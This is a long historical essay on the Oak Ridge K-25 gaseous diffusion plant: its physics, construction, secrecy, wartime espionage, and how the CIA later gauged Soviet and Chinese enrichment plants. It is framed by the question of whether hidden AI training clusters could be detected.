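# Oak Ridge's Gaseous Diffusion Plant and the Detection of Undeclared AI Training Clusters

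## What was the Oak Ridge gaseous diffusion plant, and why was it so large?

K-25 was a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The United States Army built it in secret during the Second World War to help make the material for the first atomic bombs, and its main building was then the largest in the world. Artificial intelligence has again raised the question of whether outsiders can detect an industrial process that its owner wants to hide. The plant's history bears on that question, and on whether the signs that reveal an enrichment plant would also reveal a hidden cluster of AI chips.

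An enrichment plant raises the share of a rare kind of uranium atom that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. K-25 did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas thousands of times through porous metal barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A frontier training cluster is a group of linked AI chips, the specialised processors that do machine-learning arithmetic, large enough to train a model near the leading edge. An undeclared cluster is one its owner hides from an authority or treaty partner entitled to know of it. That would matter if, for example, governments agreed to limit or register large training runs.

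A signature is an outward sign, such as heat, power draw or building work, that lets outsiders recognise a facility. K-25 had almost every kind of signature, on an enormous scale. A frontier AI cluster can match K-25 in power draw and cost, but the cluster's owner can move the chips, divide them among several sites and put them in ordinary buildings. K-25's engineers had no comparable freedom because of how gaseous diffusion works.

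### One pass through the barrier

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7 percent of the atoms, or one in 140, are uranium-235, which splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest are uranium-238. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them depends on their difference in weight, which is only three units in 238, or 1.3 percent.

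The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project, explained the choice of gas and its consequences in its history of the plant. Diffusion needs a gas, and the only suitable uranium compound known was uranium hexafluoride, which has six fluorine atoms for each uranium atom. It is solid at room temperature and turns to gas at about 56 °C. Fluorine has a single natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules comes from the uranium alone. But the fluorine adds weight to both molecules, bringing the light one to 349 atomic mass units and the heavy one to 352, which reduces the relative difference to 0.85 percent.

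The Scottish chemist Thomas Graham found in 1829 that gases escape through tiny openings at rates inversely proportional to the square root of their molecular weight. For uranium hexafluoride, Graham's law gives

α = √(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Gas that has just crossed a perfect barrier contains 1.0043 times as many light molecules for each heavy one as the gas it came from. This number is called the ideal separation factor. According to the Manhattan District's design volume, one ideal pass raises the uranium-235 content from 0.71 percent to 0.713 percent.

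Even that small gain depends on very fine holes. Molecules must pass through without colliding with one another, because gas that streams through a wide hole carries both isotopes along equally. The physicist Henry Smyth described the requirements in the government's 1945 public account of the bomb project, in a chapter available as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. The holes could be hardly wider than a hundredth of a micron, a tenth of the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and a square inch of barrier needed billions of them. The barrier also had to withstand a pressure difference of one atmosphere and resist a gas that attacks most metals, since corrosion would plug the holes.

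### From one stage to a cascade

One pass enriches the gas only slightly, so the engineers linked many passes, called stages, in a series called a cascade. Each K-25 stage had a cooler, a control valve, two pumps and a tank-like vessel called a diffuser, which held the barrier. One pump fed the diffuser a blend of enriched gas from the stage below and depleted gas from the stage above. About half of this blend crossed the barrier, and the second pump carried it up to the next stage. The other half, slightly poorer in uranium-235, returned to the stage below.

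Fresh uranium hexafluoride entered about a tenth of the way up the cascade. The stages above that point enriched it, and those below stripped out some of the remaining uranium-235 before the waste left at the bottom.

This constant return of gas makes the lower part of a diffusion plant very big. Most of the material that leaves the top has gone up and down many times, and nearly all of the gas in the lower stages is uranium-238 that will never leave the top. The Nuclear Weapon Archive chapter estimates that the barriers of the first stage might have to pass 100,000 times the volume of gas that emerges as product. The flow falls off quickly higher up, so in principle every stage should differ in size from its neighbours, but that would have required thousands of sizes of pump and vessel. K-25's designers used four sizes, with the smallest farthest from the feed point.

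### Why 4,600 stages, and then 2,892

Every stage multiplies the ratio of light to heavy atoms by roughly the same factor, so logarithms give the number of stages. In natural uranium the ratio is 0.00711 to 0.99289, or 0.00716. At 90 percent uranium-235, the Army's first target, it is 9. The cascade has to raise the ratio about 1,257-fold. If every stage delivered the full ideal factor, the count would be

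N = ln(9 ÷ 0.00716) ÷ ln α ≈ 7.14 ÷ 0.00428 ≈ 1,670

or about 1,700 in round numbers. Textbooks treat this as the theoretical minimum, and no real plant of the K-25 type comes near it.

One reason is that the full separation factor applies only to the first trace of gas that crosses the barrier. Because light molecules tend to cross first, the remaining gas grows poorer in uranium-235, and so does the gas that crosses later. Karl Cohen, a mathematician at Columbia University, and others worked out that the best arrangement lets half the gas cross at each stage. The average gain is then 0.69 times the ideal (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), which makes the factor about 1.003 and the number of stages about 2,400.

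The other reason is that barriers are imperfect. Some gas diffuses backwards, the gas on the high-pressure side does not mix completely, and a few holes are always too large. When Eugene Booth, Hugh Paxton and C. B. Slade made the first experimental separation of uranium hexafluoride at Columbia, they got a separation factor of only 1.0014. A plant with that factor at every stage would need about 5,100 stages to reach 90 percent uranium-235.

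The table compares these cases with the Army's own designs, counting only the stages above the feed point. The 90 percent figure in the last row assumes that the 4,600-stage design had the same small proportion of stripping stages as the plant the Army built.

| Gain per stage | Stages to 36.6 percent | Stages to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0043, the full ideal factor | 1,030 | 1,670 |
| 1.0030, half the gas crossing a perfect barrier | 1,480 | 2,400 |
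| 1.0014, the first laboratory separation | 3,140 | 5,100 |
| about 1.0017, implied by the Army's designs | 2,622 | about 4,170 |

The last row is inferred from the published stage counts, but both designs imply a real gain of about 1.0017 a stage, a little over half of what a perfect barrier would give. The estimate of 4,600 stages was therefore about what the arithmetic required with barriers somewhat better than the first laboratory sample, without a large margin for error.

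The plant's target enrichment changed several times. In November 1942 the project's planners had in mind a 600-stage unit that would only double the concentration of uranium-235. A review committee appointed on 21 November by Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the project's director, recommended going straight to 4,600 stages and a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90 percent. By the summer of 1943 nobody had made a satisfactory barrier, and the leading candidate looked too brittle, especially for the upper stages. Groves asked for cost and completion estimates for plants enriching to 5, 15, 36.6 and 90 percent, and on 18 August 1943 he authorised the 36.6 percent plant.

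The plant's 2,892 stages, 2,622 above the feed point and 270 below, follow from the same logarithms. Counted in multiplications of the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, 36.6 percent is about three-fifths of the way from natural uranium to 90 percent, and three-fifths of the 4,600 stages needed for 90 percent is about 2,800. Stopping at 36.6 percent eliminated about 1,700 stages but saved proportionately less space and power, because the missing stages were at the top of the cascade, where the equipment was smallest.

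### Why the process uses so much electricity

Gas crosses a barrier because the pressure is lower on the far side. The early calculations assumed one atmosphere in front and a tenth of an atmosphere behind. Before the next stage can use the gas, a pump has to squeeze it back to full pressure, and the half that did not cross has lost some pressure too and also needs pumping. For an ideal pump working at constant temperature, the work on each mole of gas is

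W = RT ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and p₁ ÷ p₂ the pressure ratio. With a tenfold ratio and a warm gas this comes to about 6 kilojoules for every 352 grams. The sum is modest, but the pump spends it on every molecule in the stream, light or heavy, for a gain of less than a fifth of a percent. The next barrier then throws the pressure away and the next pump has to restore it.

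Project engineers eventually specified pumps with compression ratios of only 2.3 to 3.2. A smaller pressure drop across the barrier reduces the compression needed at each stage, but it also leaves higher pressure behind the barrier, so more gas diffuses back and each stage separates less. The plant then needs more stages, which offsets part of the saving.

Gaseous diffusion uses far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Extracting a kilogram of pure uranium-235 from a large stock of natural uranium takes at least about 0.015 kilowatt-hours, which a 60-watt bulb uses in 15 minutes. K-25 was designed to draw 193,000 kilowatts, or about 4.6 million kilowatt-hours a day, and was first planned to produce one kilogram a day. Nearly all of the difference goes into recompressing gas after it expands. Later machines avoid most of this loss by spinning the gas to separate the isotopes, so they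 need far less electricity.

The energy used for pumping turned into heat, which the plant had to remove. Two pump houses and two cooling towers supplied 135 million gallons of water a day to the motors and compressors. The Manhattan District put the pumping plant's full capacity at 170 million gallons a day and compared it with the normal needs of a city of five million. If the plant's whole design power load went into heating the 135-million-gallon flow, the water would warm by about 8 °C.

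### The building and its site

The name K-25 combined the K of Kellex, the company that designed the plant, with 25, a wartime code for uranium-235. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created Kellex as a subsidiary for this one job, partly for secrecy. The name first meant the enriched uranium, then the plant, and eventually the whole site.

The main process plant, K-25, was a U-shaped chain of 54 connected four-storey buildings, half a mile long and a quarter of a mile across. Fifty-one of them held the cascade, and three held equipment for removing stray light gases from it. Together they had 5.26 million square feet of floor and enclosed 97.5 million cubic feet, a larger volume than the Pentagon's. Transformers and ventilation filled the basement. The floor above held the stages, grouped by six in sealed steel cells. Above them were a pipe gallery and, at the top, an operating floor with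 the instruments. Operators could shut off one cell, or a whole building, while the rest kept running.

Much of this volume was needed to house the barrier, which had an area of about 7.5 million square feet, or 172 acres, inside buildings that covered 60 acres of ground. The process also ran below atmospheric pressure, so any leak would draw in air, and its moisture would react with the gas and leave a solid that clogged the barriers. The designers therefore enclosed the process equipment in 6 million cubic feet of specially dried air. The builders had to meet standards of cleanliness that the Manhattan District compared to a surgical ward's, and a single fingerprint on an inner surface was enough to fail inspection.

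The site was also hard to build on, because the equipment had to stand on one level floor and the chosen valley had knolls that rose 45 feet above the low ground. The contractors used a method from dam and airfield construction, laying soil in six-inch layers, adjusting its moisture and rolling each layer hard before adding the next. The usual remedy, sinking thousands of concrete shafts to bedrock, would have taken too long. Crews excavated about 3.5 million cubic yards of soil and rock. The Manhattan District's general volume gives a lower figure, 2.8 million cubic yards of cut and fill, possibly because the compilers counted different things.

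The site first needed better access. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, contractors struggled with primitive roads throughout the summer of 1943. The Army's builders laid a 5.1-mile road to US Route 70 and a 5-mile road to the state highway, and replaced a Clinch River ferry with a 360-foot bridge. They also built a 10.7-mile railway spur from the village of Blair, with nearly 13 miles of sidings. By 1946 the line had brought in close to 60,000 carloads of freight.

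Construction workers could not easily commute over such roads, and there were few rooms to rent nearby, so J. A. Jones Construction, the main builder, put up a camp that became known as Happy Valley. It held 15,000 people in dormitories, barracks, 1,153 trailers and 1,590 hutments (small prefabricated huts), and it had a school, a theatre and eight cafeterias. A second contractor ran a smaller camp for 2,100. The workforce on the K-25 site peaked at 25,266 in May 1945. By that summer, according to the Department of Energy, 61,000 people lived in and around Oak Ridge, on land that the Army had begun to acquire less than three years before.

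The plant, including a later extension called K-27, cost about 480 million dollars, or roughly 6.8 billion in 2025 money. By another tally, K-25 had cost 512 million dollars by the end of 1945, about a quarter of everything the United States had spent on the bomb project up to then. Such totals vary with the cut-off date and with how much research and early operation they include.

### From site choice to first output

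The plant went from contract to production in 27 months. In April 1942, according to the Department of Energy, a survey group favoured Oak Ridge for a full-scale enrichment plant, and in June the Army recommended putting all its full-scale plants there. On 14 December 1942 the Army signed a secret letter contract with Kellogg for the 4,600-stage design, though Kellogg did not guarantee that the plant would work.

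Representatives of the Army, Kellex and the future operator, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, inspected the Tennessee reservation on 18 January 1943. The Army also considered places near Shasta Dam in California and on the Columbia River in Washington state, where drier air would have suited the process better. Groves chose Oak Ridge in April, largely because the Army already had the land. He approved a site for the plant's own power station on 3 May, and work there began on 1 June. The design for the main building outgrew its first location, near the high school in the village of Wheat, and on 24 June the Army approved a larger site beside Poplar Creek.

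Work on the main process area began on 20 October 1943, and cranes lifted the first steel frames on 19 January 1944. Groves had finally chosen the type of barrier three days earlier, so the builders were putting up a half-mile building around a component that nobody could yet make in quantity. The parts for a true pilot plant did not exist either, so engineers tested the pumps, instruments and barriers separately on small rigs. The first section was ready for trial runs on 17 April 1944, but there were no barriers to install in it.

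Production began in March 1945, about 21 months after the Army settled on the site. Since each section could run on its own, the operators started the plant piece by piece while construction continued. The Nuclear Weapon Archive chapter remarks that there was no dramatic start-up date. This matters for detection because no single event showed an observer that the plant had gone from construction to operation.

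In 1945 the Army made bomb material by running three Oak Ridge plants in sequence. S-50, which separated the isotopes by heat in liquid uranium hexafluoride, raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to nearly 2 percent. K-25 raised it to about 23 percent, and Y-12, which used magnets to sort the atoms by weight, raised it to about 84 percent. K-27, a 540-stage cascade that the Army authorised on 31 March 1945 and finished that December, later supplied K-25 with partly enriched feed. According to the Department of Energy, K-25 was producing far more by the autumn of 1945 than its designers had predicted, and gaseous diffusion became the only enrichment process the United States used during the Cold War.

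### Which signs came from the process

The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) has separate chapters on land acquisition, manpower, electric power, and communications and transportation. These topics nearly match the signatures that a plant like K-25 leaves outside its fence. The signatures do not all have the same cause, and someone hiding a plant could avoid some more easily than others.

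Much of the excavation and camp building resulted from haste and the choice of a hilly, thinly settled valley. A builder with ten years and a flat site near a city could have moved less earth and housed hardly anyone. Signs like these also fade. The Army handed the construction camps over to a housing contractor in January 1946, and the operating companies never employed more than 11,030 people at K-25, less than half the peak number of builders.

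The plant needed so much barrier area, power and cooling water because the gain at each stage was less than a fifth of a percent. Better barriers would have reduced these needs somewhat, but no choice of site or schedule could have removed them. They lasted as long as the pumps ran, which at Oak Ridge was until August 1985, counting the newer diffusion plants that the government added after the war.

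## Who found out about the plant while it was secret?

Thousands of people knew that the Army was building something enormous at Oak Ridge, including the families whose farms it took, but very few of them knew what it was for. Despite all the earth-moving, electricity and labour there, Germany, the enemy that the project's leaders feared most, seems never to have learned that the plant existed. The Soviet Union, an ally, learned a good deal about it from people who worked on the project.

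### How the Army protected the plant's purpose

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Army security officers thought total secrecy was unlikely in such a large project and concentrated on protecting its scientific ideas, industrial methods and military aims. Their main tool was compartmentalisation, the rule that each person should receive only the information he needed for his job.

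The rule affected how the Army designed and bought its plants. Officials divided up the blueprints so that each one revealed as little as possible about the whole. They required suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several firms. Kellex, a separate company that Kellogg set up for the job, designed K-25 from offices in the Woolworth Building in Manhattan, and its staff eventually passed 3,700. Chrysler turned over a whole Detroit factory to making diffusers, a job its executives called Project X-100. The factory's workers could see that the order was unusual, but they could learn little from it about the plant the diffusers were for.

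Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Bill Ragan, who worked for the company that operated K-25, said in a 1947 radio programme that he had spent three years in front of a panel, turning a valve whenever the hand on a dial moved. Another man told his manager he was leaving because he had watched two smokestacks for two months and never seen any smoke, but the stacks were air intakes. People also noticed that freight cars arrived full and left empty. An enrichment plant does take in a great deal of material and send out very little, but only someone who already knew about isotope separation could have recognised the clue. At Y-12, the magnetic separation plant, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process.

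The physicist Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had made the project's scientists take 18 months longer to realise that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. Groves held that it kept people at their own work and made them more efficient. He may have been right about valve operators, but Szilard was talking about scientists, who had to combine results from different laboratories.

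On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of materials that included uranium. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had at first worried that the request would do more harm than good. The censors also advised him against a total news blackout near the sites, because readers around Oak Ridge would wonder why their newspapers had suddenly stopped reporting evictions and court cases. The Army therefore let the papers print local news that did not reveal the purpose of the work.

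Army staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines and found several slips. In 1943 *Business Week* ran an item about the laundry at what it called probably the Army's most secret project. Late that year several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's Selective Service, the military draft agency, on a secret weapon in production at the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for the Oak Ridge reservation. He said the weapon "possibly might be the one to end the war". The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far. The project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, and even taken together, the printed slips did not describe K-25.

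### What the neighbours and Congress knew

The Army's arrival in Tennessee was on the public record. The Army displaced more than 1,000 families, some with two weeks' notice, and in November 1942 over 200 landowners met to organise a legal challenge. Their congressman demanded an investigation. In August 1943 a House subcommittee held public hearings in Clinton and Kingston, the two nearest county seats, on the land purchases. Work on K-25's power station was already under way by then.

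People couldn't tell from any of this what the site was for, and they supplied their own explanations. Governor Prentice Cooper tore up the proclamation that closed the reservation to the public and called the place "an experiment in socialism". He visited the site that November, after the Army had offered federal money for roads. Security officers recorded a rumour that Eleanor Roosevelt was building a model socialist community there.

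A few members of Congress learned about the project because it needed money. At first it drew on funds already assigned to the Army's engineers, but by early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least 600 million dollars for the next fiscal year, too much to take without explanation. On 18 February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, briefed three leaders of the House. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. These legislators then got the appropriations passed, and the vast majority of members voted without knowing what the money would buy.

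A few members of Congress objected. In February 1945 Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, told the War Department that he had heard rumours of extravagance and wanted to inspect the sites before approving more money. Stimson persuaded him not to object on the floor in return for a visit to some outlying installations. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days touring Oak Ridge. An outside observer with the same budget figures would have known that the government was spending heavily on something it would not describe, which was not unusual in wartime.

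### What Germany and Japan knew

Neither Germany nor Japan had aircraft that could photograph Tennessee and return, so they would have had to learn of the plant through agents, leaks or inference. Ray Smith, the historian of the Y-12 plant, notes that German agents passed through East Tennessee, but before the Army had chosen the site. The Manhattan Project's leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign, but according to the National Counterintelligence Center they found no evidence of one during the war.

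Groves's own notes qualify that statement. *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes his account of a meeting in June 1944. The Americans had caught German agents entering the United States through Portugal, and Groves had written the messages sent back to Germany in their names. Some of his staff wanted to report that no atomic work was going on, but Groves overruled them. His messages described a small academic effort that would come to nothing, and placed it at universities and with people who had nothing to do with the project.

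About the same time, a rumour much nearer the truth reached Berlin. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, recalled in 1964 that an aide of Hermann Göring had come to him in the summer of 1944 about a message from Lisbon. It warned that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sued for peace. The aide asked whether the Americans could already have such a weapon. Heisenberg remembered answering that it was extremely unlikely, though not impossible, because a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort and he could not imagine that the Americans had already made that effort. In 1945, while the British were holding him at Farm Hall in England, he had said that his answer was simply no.

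Heisenberg's memory of the wording shifted, but in both versions he discounted the report. He was right about the industrial effort. By then the first section of K-25 was standing, though it did not yet have its barriers. Heisenberg reasoned from what he thought a country at war could manage, and nobody had shown him any evidence of the plant. Wellerstein suggests that Groves's messages may have reached Berlin garbled into the Dresden threat, but he calls the evidence scant.

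Other German scientists knew roughly as much. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, said after the war that he and his colleagues had noticed when foreign papers on the subject stopped appearing and had concluded that the work had become secret. None of them thought that anyone would finish a bomb before the war ended. In August 1944 a German physics magazine printed a report, relayed from London through Stockholm, that the Americans were testing a uranium bomb. The report gave an absurd crater radius of 40 kilometres for five kilograms of uranium. Germany therefore had hints of an American programme, but there is no sign that it knew about Oak Ridge.

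American security records contain no sign that Japan knew about the project either. Japan did interrupt it once, by accident, on 10 March 1945, when one of the unguided balloon bombs it was releasing across the Pacific hit a power line and briefly shut down the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. The Americans concluded that the balloons were not aimed at Hanford.

### How the Soviet Union learned about diffusion

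The first Soviet clue was the absence of new American papers on fission, which Hahn had also noticed. In April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, began persuading physicists to withhold papers on uranium fission, and most complied. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, searched the journals for American work on fission and found that it had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

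Flyorov was right, but he could not have learned about K-25 from the missing papers. They began to disappear more than two years before the Army acquired any land in Tennessee, and their absence did not reveal the method, the location or how far the work had progressed. Hahn drew the same inference as Flyorov but did not think it urgent.

The Soviets got details from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had taken refuge in Britain and was already passing British atomic secrets to Soviet military intelligence. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he joined a British delegation at Columbia University in New York in late 1943 and worked on gaseous diffusion. The Americans accepted British assurances about him without further inquiry. Harry Gold, a Soviet intelligence courier, contacted him in early 1944.

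On 9 February 1944 Leonid Kvasnikov, a Soviet intelligence officer in New York, cabled the head of foreign intelligence in Moscow about Fuchs. According to notes on the cable from the television series NOVA, Fuchs was offering secrets about gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, the processes used at K-25 and Y-12. Moscow already had a source on gaseous diffusion three weeks after cranes lifted the first steel frames at K-25, and more than a year before production began.

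Compartmentalisation probably gave little protection against someone like Fuchs, because anyone working on the theory of a diffusion plant needed to understand the process, while a valve operator could do his job without knowing what flowed through the pipe. Soviet intelligence also looked for engineers. The journalist Sarah Pruitt recounts that Julius Rosenberg, later executed as a Soviet spy, encouraged his friend Russell McNutt in late 1943 to take a job at Kellex. McNutt was a civil engineer, so his work would have brought him closer to the plant's structure than to its physics.

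The third route was a spy inside Oak Ridge. George Koval, an American trained by Soviet military intelligence, had returned from the Soviet Union to spy in New York before the US Army drafted him. The Army sent him to study electrical engineering and, in August 1944, picked him for a detachment of technically trained soldiers. It posted him to Oak Ridge as a health physics officer, responsible for protecting people from radiation. The post came with top-secret clearance, according to FBI files cited by the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

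Koval's health physics job gave him a reason to move about the site. A CIA (2021) review of Ann Hagedorn's biography *Sleeper Agent* repeats her account that he drove an Army jeep across the reservation every day and met his Soviet contacts in New York while on leave. Hagedorn says Koval gave Moscow details of the layout of plants at Oak Ridge and, after a transfer in June 1945, at Dayton, Ohio. Much of this rests on documents and histories from Soviet military intelligence, which had reason to exaggerate its own agent's importance. The nuclear historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, called the Oak Ridge posting "just a lucky hit", because nobody in Moscow could have arranged for the US Army to send Koval there.

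The Americans underestimated how much they had lost. Their investigators broke up Soviet rings at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and the Manhattan District's secret history concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. The Federation of American Scientists found that conclusion when the government released a missing page. The National Counterintelligence Center dates Fuchs's first disclosures to June 1945, about 16 months after the cable from New York. The public learned about Koval only in November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award. Security officers could infer little about the spies they had missed from the number they had caught.

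### The search for a German Oak Ridge

The Allies were also trying to learn about a secret atomic program, Germany's. From 1942, American scientists feared that Germany was ahead, and in the summer of 1943 Groves took control of intelligence on foreign atomic work. *The Principal Uncertainty*, by the historian Vincent Houghton (2013), describes an effort that relied mainly on scientists and documents. Its best-known part was the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to find German research.

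The mission learned little at first. After talking to Italian and exiled physicists, the scientist James Fisk reported in February 1944 that his evidence was "indirect and for the most part negative". That June the Italian physicist Gian Carlo Wick showed an American agent a letter from Heisenberg, whose laboratory had moved to a wooded region in southern Germany. In August Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leading French atomic physicist, told the mission that the Germans had made little progress, but he did not know for certain. Catalogues and papers from the University of Rennes gave the locations of German scientists and pointed the mission towards Strasbourg. By November captured documents had convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany was not building a bomb, though many officials in America remained sceptical.

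American intelligence made little effort to investigate Japan. Houghton explains that officials thought Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough trained physicists for a bomb, and that they had seen no sign of Japanese interest in one. They were right about Japan, but they had reasoned from the resources they believed it had, much as Heisenberg did when he misjudged America.

The Nevington War Museum's *ALSOS Missions* describes how repeated references in the captured papers drew attention to Hechingen, a small town at the edge of the Black Forest. According to postwar recollections, the Allies also had a scare there in late 1944, when aerial photographs of the surrounding country showed new camps, rail spurs and power lines, and analysts feared that Germany was building its own Oak Ridge. The works turned out to be for extracting oil from shale. The evidence for this story is weaker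 than the evidence for what the Allies found in the town itself.

If the story is right, the analysts' mistake was reasonable. Any large project built quickly in thinly settled country would need camps and new railways, as Oak Ridge did. The analysts were also right to worry about Hechingen. In April 1945 an Anglo-American party seized most of the leading German physicists there, along with their institute, and found an unfinished experimental reactor in a rock cellar at nearby Haigerloch. The actual German project was small enough to fit into existing buildings and a cellar, and the Allies traced it through letters, documents and people.

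People can know that a large facility stands in a particular place without knowing what it does. Oak Ridge's neighbours could see the plant but could not identify it. At Hechingen, the analysts saw the shale works but misidentified them. Fuchs could identify the process from New York without ever seeing the finished plant. Getting from either kind of knowledge to the other usually takes some prior idea of what to look for.

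### What satellites would have shown

No satellites existed in the 1940s, but we can infer part of what they would have shown from K-25's dimensions. In images from Landsat, the long-running American civilian satellite programme, each pixel covers an area 30 metres across, so the main building would have measured about 27 pixels by 13. That resolution is coarse by modern standards, but it would have been enough to show the building's U shape.

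Monthly satellite images would have shown the new roads and power station in the summer of 1943 and the steel frames in early 1944, giving an observer more than a year's warning before production began. Once the plant was running, a heat-sensing satellite would probably have detected the cooling towers and the warm water.

Identifying the plant from above would have been harder. A photograph would not have shown the barriers or the gas behind them. The United States was building many large war plants at the time, and an aluminium smelter could have explained a power station of that size. The best clue would have been the combination of heavy power and cooling water use, little smoke, and hardly any visible product.

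German analysts with such pictures could have shown Heisenberg stronger evidence than a rumour from Lisbon. He already believed that a bomb required a huge industrial plant, so seeing a half-mile building with its own power station might have changed his answer. Soviet analysts would have been even better able to interpret the pictures, because Fuchs could have told them what kind of process needed a building like that.

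## How were later secret enrichment plants found or missed?

After 1945 the United States had to look for other countries' nuclear sites like Oak Ridge. According to the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union put its ten closed nuclear cities in dense forest, deep in the interior, and left them off its maps. Work on the first of them began in 1946 and 1947.

A diffusion plant in a forest still needed a great deal of electricity, and its power lines crossed open country. The CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt believed that good photographs of an enrichment plant would reveal its power supply, cooling water, size and new construction. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls persuading an Air Force colleague to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission in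 December 1949. Nearly nine years later, Lowenhaupt's office got some of the same information from a picture the Soviets had published.

### Reading the Urals power grid

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, showed his colleague Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* explains how Reeves used it to estimate a secret plant's power supply. The photograph showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals power system. A board on the wall looked like a diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and part of the board was outside the frame.

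Reeves wanted to know how much electricity reached Kyshtym, where the Soviets made plutonium, and Verkh Neyvinsk, where they had a gaseous diffusion plant. He was also interested in an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, farther north. The CIA already knew about all these places, but the analysts needed the photograph to judge how much the plants could produce, because a diffusion plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses.

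Economists at the agency estimated how much power the region generated, subtracted what ordinary industry and towns would use, and assigned the rest to the atomic sites. Reeves tried to trace the power lines into each site and calculate how much they carried. Managers doubted that either method would give reliable figures.

Reeves began by looking for a station he could recognise. A long panel at the lower left of the picture had transmission lines connected in a pattern he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, in a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. The Soviets had also published that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. By following these lines across the board, he identified four more panels.

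Reeves then tested whether certain dots stood for generators. On a visit in 1957, British engineers had counted eight generators at the South Urals power station and five at the Mid-Urals station, and the panels for the two stations had matching numbers of dots. He concluded that the board covered the whole region, with south to the right, and that it showed only the main 220- and 110-kilovolt lines.

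The atomic sites stood out because they had large substations that no city needed. In another copy of the photograph, cropped slightly higher, Reeves found signs of a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh Neyvinsk that the first copy had cut off. The second copy still did not show the lines feeding it. The technical press had reported two lines from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to Sverdlovsk, but the board showed only one reaching the city from the north.

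A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals resolved the puzzle by giving the length of the first line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Two lines ran as far as the diffusion plant there, and only one continued. The Americans then obtained a photograph of the route from a camera balloon they recovered from the water in Iceland. The line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the power station at its northern end existed to supply the atomic sites.

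Reeves now knew of seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines feeding Verkh Neyvinsk, and the generating stations behind them. He calculated how the current would divide among the connected lines. In April 1959 he estimated the supply to the diffusion plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what Oak Ridge was using by then. He estimated 150 megawatts for the Kyshtym reactor and up to 100 for the unidentified complex. The work had taken about eight months and drawn on 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and the pictures showed that his figure was only about 10 percent too high.

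A later American diffusion plant used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. At that rate, 1,000 megawatts would provide about 3.6 million SWU a year, enough to produce about 17 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Older Soviet equipment probably did less with the same power, so these figures are rough upper limits.

Reeves had the great advantage of knowing which substations to ask about. CIA analysts who started from the electricity supply had less success. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes how analysts searched satellite photographs for new industry that might account for the region's large power supply. They found no significant industry in the areas free of cloud.

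### Lanzhou and the limits of a photograph

China's first enrichment plant stood beside the Yellow River at Lanzhou. Soviet engineers helped build it until Moscow withdrew them in 1960. By April 1962, American analysts suspected that it was a diffusion plant but thought it was unfinished, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962).

They made a more definite judgement in a July 1963 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). Photographs from 1959 had shown a main building nearly complete on the outside but without a power supply. Those from March and June 1963 showed a substation and two transmission lines, one of them apparently finished. Only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place, and the hydroelectric station that seemed to be meant for the plant needed much more work.

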